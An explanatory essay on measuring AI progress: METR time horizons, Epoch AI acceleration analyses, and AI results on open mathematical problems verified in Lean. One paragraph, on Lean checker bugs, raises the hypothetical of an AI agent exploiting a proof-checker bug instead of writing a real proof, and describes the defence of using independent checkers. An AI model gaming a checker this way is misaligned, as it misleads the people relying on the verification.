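METR's time horizon is measured in a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.) Where it has no such times, it relies mostly on experts' estimates. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula as

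probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours.

The two hours in a model's two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are usually several times faster. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

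Horizons also vary widely by type of work. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that they were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

The measured rate of progress depends on which tasks METR includes and when the trend starts. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports these doubling times:

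| Models released | Old set of tasks | New set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the new set uses old measurements for the earliest models. On both sets, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later date, which suggests that progress has accelerated. But changing the tasks alone made progress since 2023 look noticeably faster, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

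Long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. One of the author's colleagues at METR pointed out that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the measured acceleration in 2025 is too.

### From 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks

A single measurement can establish little, even when the result is striking. In late 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Taken at face value, that is log₂(12/5) ≈ 1.26 doublings in 2.5 months, or one doubling about every two months.

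*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If horizons doubled every six months, close to the old trend, a model released 2.5 months after a model with a five-hour horizon would have a horizon of 5 × 2^(2.5/6), or 6.7 hours. With the 131-day doubling time it would be about 7.5 hours, and with the 89-day one about 9 hours. All three are within the interval, so this measurement alone cannot show whether the trend had changed.

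Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would have shifted both estimates in the same direction. For this reason, METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate figures. The overlap between the two models' intervals is therefore not enough to conclude that Opus 4.6 might be no better than Opus 4.5.

Forecasters can also look at results on individual tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and reliably solved four of them. Cotra therefore abandoned a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 as much too low.

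The choice of statistical method matters too. METR re-examined its figure of just under 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in March 2026:

- With only the tasks that METR has kept private, it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public ones, and METR suspected that the gap mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.
- A correction for errors in the estimated length of tasks lowered it to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR was very unsure of the size of this correction.
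- When METR pretended that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the figure fell to nine hours. Better results lowered the estimate because a few failures on very easy tasks had forced the curve to be too shallow, which pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks.

METR had already corrected a calculation error that made the curves too shallow and so raised recent models' horizons. Most of the reasonable alternatives it tried lowered the estimates for the newest models but left them within the original intervals. METR thinks the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty.

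### Did progress speed up after 2024?

A trend across many models is better evidence than a comparison of two. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used the ECI to test whether the rate of progress had changed. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when released. It then compared one straight line through those scores with two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the break.

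The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. AIC was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two, which favours two lines by a factor of e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2), or about 13.5. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured two lines by a factor of 5.7. These results are fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of a change.

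Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on thousands of random resamplings of the data. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. A similar test on METR's time horizons found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

There are several reasons for caution. There are only seventeen data points, and the early ones are imprecise. The 90% interval for the original GPT-4 covered 18 ECI points, more than a year of progress at the faster rate. Trying thousands of dates also gives the two lines more chances to fit random variation, and the penalty for extra parameters does not fully account for this. Epoch AI had not compared the two lines with a smooth curve, though it acknowledged when discussing the method behind the index that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

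Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed that last problem by testing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. Predicting later results is harder than fitting past ones, because a curve that bends to follow random variation usually predicts badly.

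They used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data do not show exactly how the pace changed.

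The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such tasks. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so it might have missed a real change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The evidence for a faster trend is good in those two fields and weak elsewhere.

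### The latest readings

In an update with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI counted every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so dividing the models into these two groups is almost the same as dividing them by date. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes around the same time, such as more computing power.

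The update also makes it possible to test for a new jump. Extended to mid-September, the line for reasoning models reached about 166, and Epoch AI gave a 90% chance that a record-setting model at that time would score between about 162 and 171. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported an ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model set a record, but it was almost exactly on the trend. It scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. By November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the ECI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

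The index measures models tested under ordinary conditions, not what 10,000 copies of an unreleased model can do together, so the Navier–Stokes proof could appear in the same month as an unremarkable ECI reading. Steady progress can also produce a sudden first success, as in the example with 20 steps.

METR's measurements had come close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80% time horizon of just over three hours was already close to what the LEAP panel expected for the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

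In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the result as continued exponential growth in some abilities, with weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this supports the view that the fast trend continued rather than accelerated further.

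There is some evidence of a second acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's main estimate was that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement came from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

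Forecasters can compare a claimed gain with the public scores in Epoch AI's data. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's models gained 23.5 points, or 13.5 a year. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 12.5 points, or 23 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. Measuring from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1, which scored 164 in September, lowers the rate to about 17 points a year and the speed-up to 1.3 times. Both speed-ups are within METR's interval but below its central estimate. Some of the gain was catching up, since Opus 4.5 was about three points behind the best model when it came out and Fable 5 set a new record.

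## What separates original research from a hard exam

A model could improve quickly at exams without ever doing research. To decide whether models have moved from one to the other, a forecaster needs a definition of original research that applies to particular results. Four conditions cover what people usually mean by it:

1. Nobody knew the answer when the work began.
2. The result is correct.
3. Experts care about it.
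4. The stated author did the decisive work.

A model that multiplies two random 500-digit numbers has probably found a correct answer that nobody knew, but no expert wants that answer. A model may also help settle an important question by writing out a proof from a professor's detailed sketch, but in that case the professor did the decisive work. Whether experts care is the most subjective of the four conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom used a workable test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They wanted problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field.

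### A ladder of tasks

Mathematical tasks form a rough ladder from exams to research:

- Exam questions test standard methods.
- Olympiad problems need ingenuity but only school mathematics.
- Research-level problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, need specialist knowledge as well.
- Unpublished lemmas come from real research. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. Its author knows the proof, but a model can't look it up.
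- Open problems have no known answer.
- Choosing the question comes before all of these. A researcher decides what is worth asking, and may have to invent new definitions in order to ask it.

By the fall of 2026, models had nearly reached the top scores on tasks with known answers. Scores on FrontierMath had reached 94%. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models won gold but none solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasts.

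### Lemmas that nobody had published

Eleven mathematicians designed First Proof to test models on real research questions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argued in *First Proof* that contest questions do not reflect how mathematicians work. They also thought it hard to tell whether a model had solved a research question or found the answer in the literature. So they took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less that they had never presented or posted online. They released the questions in early February 2026 and the proofs about a week later.

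In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and accepted that another, which it had first believed correct, was wrong. Together, the entrants' models solved more than half of the questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But the organisers did not grade the entries or control how much people helped the models, and OpenAI's staff had prompted its models by hand. The results were good evidence that models could help prove real lemmas, but weaker evidence that they could prove them alone.

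For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three harnesses from university teams (programs that call a model many times and combine its work). Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten questions, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

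The experts found some solutions inventive. One question, about an equation with random disturbances, had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and a system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees. Other solutions were weaker than they looked. They often gave the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments".

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round in October. At least one system solved each of the ten questions. The best harness, ProofCouncil, solved nine for $1,888, and the model it used, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven by itself for $36. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more questions than in June. That is a small gain, and the questions were new, so an easier set could explain some of it. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), solved none.

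### Problems that nobody had solved

Success on the First Proof lemmas does not meet the condition that nobody knew the answer, because someone had already proved them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark released in January 2026, consists of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. There is no answer key, so a program written for each problem checks whether a proposed solution works. This method suits problems that ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a network with certain properties, but most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement. Adamczewski and Bloom reported Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model might score only 60%.

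Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them from the hardest and most interesting that were still open. A model must write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

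The design responds to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints about the evidence for AI's research ability. Companies announced successes but not failures, and often left out the cost and the amount of human help. It was also unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. The design addresses most of these complaints by using a fixed list of open problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance, though a model can still build on published methods.

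Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. One of the two problems involves adding every pair from a set of n different whole numbers. The goal is to find the smallest possible number of different primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted a better result. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. Ignoring constant factors, that raises the guaranteed number of primes for a set of a million numbers from about 14 to 1,000.

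The difference between GPT-6 Astra's two successes and the other models' none was probably real. The counts alone could be due to luck, because if GPT-6 Astra had a 3% chance on each problem, an equally good model would fail all 68 about 13% of the time (0.97⁶⁸). But when the researchers reran GPT-6 Astra on the two problems it had solved, it succeeded in all ten attempts, counting the originals, each for less than $300. An equally good model would therefore have been unlikely to miss both problems.

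With larger budgets and more attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68. One of the extra three dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every choice of members has a different sum. The problem is to find how small the largest number in such a set can be, and GPT-6 Astra found that it can be much smaller than Erdős had expected.

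The number of problems solved depends on how people count them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom noted that the nine were statements from seven Erdős problems, that some of these statements were only parts or variants of a problem, and that the agent had unambiguously settled just four of the seven problems.

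In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from a model it had not yet made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. It had therefore fully solved a few hundred problems, or about 6% of those tried, and most open problems were still out of its reach.

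Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The list includes solutions found with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's release. Bloom estimated that before the benchmark existed, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

### Why exam success might not carry over to research

In 2025 and early 2026, many mathematicians doubted that test results revealed much about research. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the blog Silicon Reckoner criticized "supposedly representative" tests such as the olympiad for feeding exaggerated predictions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave more detailed reasons in a comment that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted after the 2025 olympiad. Litt noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research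 takes months or years, requires long-term planning, and often has no clear measure of progress.

Litt gave another reason in a January 2026 Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. A person working on a hard problem often has to discover some intermediate fact that a model may have memorised from the literature, so a question that tests a person's reasoning may test a model's knowledge instead. A person who scored as well as the best models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models had not had similar success in research.

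Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, offered supporting data. Each FrontierMath problem has ratings for the background knowledge, the amount of working and the creativity it needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge or more working, but no worse on those that needed more creativity. Burnham and Litt took this as a sign that the benchmark was not measuring creativity. But the same pattern would appear if the model had enough creativity for all of the problems, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

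At the time of the interview, Litt thought the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easier or mid-level olympiad problems. Litt also expected that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize Problem on its own in the next ten years. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared that September.

Later results answered some of these objections better than others. A model can't solve an open problem by recalling the answer, or produce a proof that Lean accepts by guessing. The need for months of work also mattered less than Litt had supposed. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts on the Erdős problems took 5 to 84 hours, although some of the problems had been open for decades. Todd admitted expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights.

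Litt had said that well-known conjectures rarely turn out to have very short proofs, which suggested that mathematicians do not overlook many easy ones. One of those solutions, GPT-6 Astra's later proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, counts against this. The conjecture is a 1962 statement about which networks must contain a given branching pattern, and Bloom and Adamczewski called the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". A single example can't show how many other easy proofs have been overlooked, but it makes it more likely that models succeed partly by finding routes that people missed.

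Whether models have new ideas is harder to judge. Bloom had chosen problems whose solutions would probably contain new ideas, but warned that experts need time to tell these from rearrangements of old ones. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, accepted that AI was producing results at the level of PhD researchers, but still rated models far below experienced academic mathematicians. Schneier wrote this in August, before the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's 372 results.

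None of these tests measures the ability to choose questions. In both of their papers on First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues stressed that much of the important work in mathematics is finding the right question and building the concepts needed to answer it, and in June they had no concrete proposal for testing this. Litt suggested looking for signs such as an interesting new definition, a good conjecture, a new theory, or a technique with no clear precursor. Forecasters have much less evidence that AI will take over mathematical research entirely than that it will keep proving theorems.

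### Why ability could stay uneven

Litt thought models might remain very good at some kinds of mathematics and poor at others for a long time. Research draws on many skills. Human mathematicians specialise too, but there are thousands of them with different strengths, while the few leading models tend to solve the same problems. In early 2026 Litt found the models good at inequalities, where writing code helps, but weak in algebraic geometry, where it often doesn't. Litt also doubted that a model could become familiar with a newly invented mathematical object by experimenting with it, as people do, without further training.

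The second round of First Proof is consistent with this. No system made substantial progress on a geometry question that had taken its author, Larry Guth, about a third of his working time over two weeks, although one system solved a question that had occupied three specialists for over a month. Results on the Erdős problems were similarly split. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them every time it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom also made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved, and none succeeded.

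Results from October are evidence against a lasting divide between fields. The third round of First Proof ranged from geometry to statistics, and at least one system solved each question. OpenAI's 372 results came from most broad areas of mathematics. The clearer gap now is between proving a theorem and the rest of a researcher's job, such as citing earlier work and explaining proofs. Experts in the third round judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and even ProofCouncil's explanations were often poor.

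### Hard cases

A model that finds a forgotten proof may save a mathematician months of work, but it has not done original research, because someone already knew the answer. Several apparent AI solutions to Erdős problems in 2025 turned out to be finds of this kind. One question in the second round of First Proof was harder to classify. Richard Schwartz took a problem about paper Möbius strips that an earlier paper had solved, and rewrote it so that the old proof would no longer apply directly. Three systems solved the new version by translating that proof, and several solutions reused Schwartz's phrases and labels without citing the paper. The result was correct and the exact statement was new, but most of the decisive ideas were Schwartz's.

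Combining known methods can be original research, because the choice of methods can itself be the discovery. The mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Two papers that use this trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Similarly, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed a question about probability to First Proof, wrote that the main novelty of their own proof was noticing a connection to a known conjecture. A definition of original research that excluded such work would also exclude many human papers. To identify the most original ideas, Litt suggested waiting five years to see how many new results other mathematicians had built on them.

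Using thousands of agents does not disqualify a result either. Mathematicians accept the proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, even though it relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases. But needing a large search does affect how often a forecaster should expect the feat to be repeated. On the Erdős problems, about $20,000 of computing produced two solutions, and a total of more than $220,000 produced five. Other results have needed far fewer agents than the Navier–Stokes proof. A single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of OpenAI's October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

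Most of the famous AI proofs settle questions that people asked. That doesn't disqualify them as research, since Grigori Perelman did not pose the Poincaré conjecture and used tools that William Thurston and Richard Hamilton had developed. The Navier–Stokes agents also built on other people's ideas, which is normal, though it makes the new step smaller. Outsiders need the prompts to tell whether a person supplied the decisive idea during the work, and OpenAI published them for only ten of its 372 results.

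## How a research result by a model is checked

The fourth premise is that a model's research results are correct, new and the model's own. To count as original research, they must also be important to experts. Different people can check each of these four conditions, and some checks take much longer than others.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | A proof-checking program, with experts who read the formal statement | The complete proof as code |
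| Is it new? | Specialists who know the literature | Access to old and obscure papers |
| Did the model do it? | The people who ran the model, and outsiders who can see the records | Prompts, logs and some knowledge of the training data |
| Does it matter? | Mathematicians who work on the subject | Time to understand the proof and use it, often years |

A result can be impressive without being new. In September 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, noted that the model had followed a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Translating that proof into code was a remarkable feat, but mathematicians had known for three decades that the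 theorem was true.

### What a Lean check certifies

Referees usually check a proof by reading it, which can take months and still miss errors. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer generally has to check it. Writing one used to take a lot of work. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The Anthropic model wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so it is now practical for companies to attach a formal proof to a new result.

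A check in Lean has five steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. The statement uses definitions from a library, usually Mathlib, which has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 proved theorems.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof as code, which can cite any theorem already in the library.
3. Lean compiles the code, expanding it into a long chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It rejects the whole proof if a single step is invalid.
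5. Lean lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which the proof depends.

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it would reject one that skipped its hardest step, as some of the First Proof solutions did.

If a proof passes the checking software, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the conjecture, that the axioms are acceptable, and that the software works.

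### What people still have to confirm

A formal statement can look right but be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all "natural numbers" a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement does not prove it.

A mistake in writing a statement in Lean is more dangerous if it makes the statement too easy to prove than if it makes it false, since nobody could prove a false statement. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If someone wrote it as "above any number there are two primes that differ by at most 2" and forgot to require that the two primes be different, the same prime could be used twice, because it differs from itself by 0. This version would follow from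 the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

An expert can usually spot such mistakes when the statement is short. But some statements need a lot of new code because Mathlib lacks the definitions. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the formal statement false. This reasoning is weaker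 for an open conjecture, where a successful proof could also mean that the formal statement is too easy.

Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the headline. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside a title could easily have assumed that it did.

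Hidden assumptions are easier to detect. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, and a false axiom can make every later proof worthless. It also has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets a programmer leave a gap to fill later. The official reference for Lean warns that the axiom behind this placeholder can prove anything and should not appear in a finished proof. But Lean tracks the axioms behind each theorem, so an auditor can list them. A normal proof depends on at most three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation.

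Proof checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, because those checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as almost all of mathematics does.

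When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The numbers are too small to settle much by themselves. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers by Xena's count, about 55% of them without Lean code, and three of the papers without it were retracted because of a sign error. If Lean code made no difference, three retractions would all fall among the papers without it about 17% of the time (0.55³). The retractions therefore add only a little evidence, and the main reason to trust a Lean check is how it works.

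### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and it is wrong by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that, when counting primes below any number, the error never grows much faster than that number's square root. For one trillion, the square root is one million. Riemann stated the hypothesis as a claim that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on one line.

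People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note about a proof discovered with Claude. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper to referee. The proof existed only as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Its five theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, how the primes are distributed among numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

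Buzzard's blog had set out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code just eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria:

- **The statement is correct.** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on it 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument.
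- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did con-leche and several checkers written in different programming languages. The checkers ran on an exported file that could not execute any malicious code from the original.

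On 21 November, one day after the release, the communities certified that the proof was correct. Compiling so much code is difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile the slightly shorter proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every file compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted them all, and that the five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel also checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems rest and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, and Claude had helped write the proof, but the verdicts came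 from ordinary proof-checking programs. Anyone can repeat the process with the published scripts.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the short version the next day, and all six kernels accepted it. Its five theorem statements were unchanged.

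The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, but people do not yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further assumptions. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and relies on the Lean code for the missing proofs. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas themselves.

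### Whether a result is new

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether someone else proved the theorem first. The best-known case of mistaking an existing result for a new one came in October 2025. Researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-5 to search the literature on Paul Erdős's problems, and it found published solutions to ten that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

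Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post embarrassing. Weil deleted it, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature.

The search was still useful, but it was evidence that the model could find existing proofs, which is a different ability from the one Weil described. A mathematician can now check more easily whether a proof is new by asking a model to look for earlier ones before announcing it.

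Models did solve open problems soon after this episode. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported ten results on long-standing problems. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 such problems.

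Novelty is easier to judge for a famous problem, because hundreds of specialists would have noticed a published proof. An unpublished proof is harder to rule out. In a comment under Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis, Noah Snyder raised the possibility that a person had proved it several months earlier, in far fewer pages. If so, historians would have to divide the credit differently, but Claude's proof would be weaker evidence of ability only if Claude or Alpöge had seen the earlier work.

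### Who did the work on Navier–Stokes

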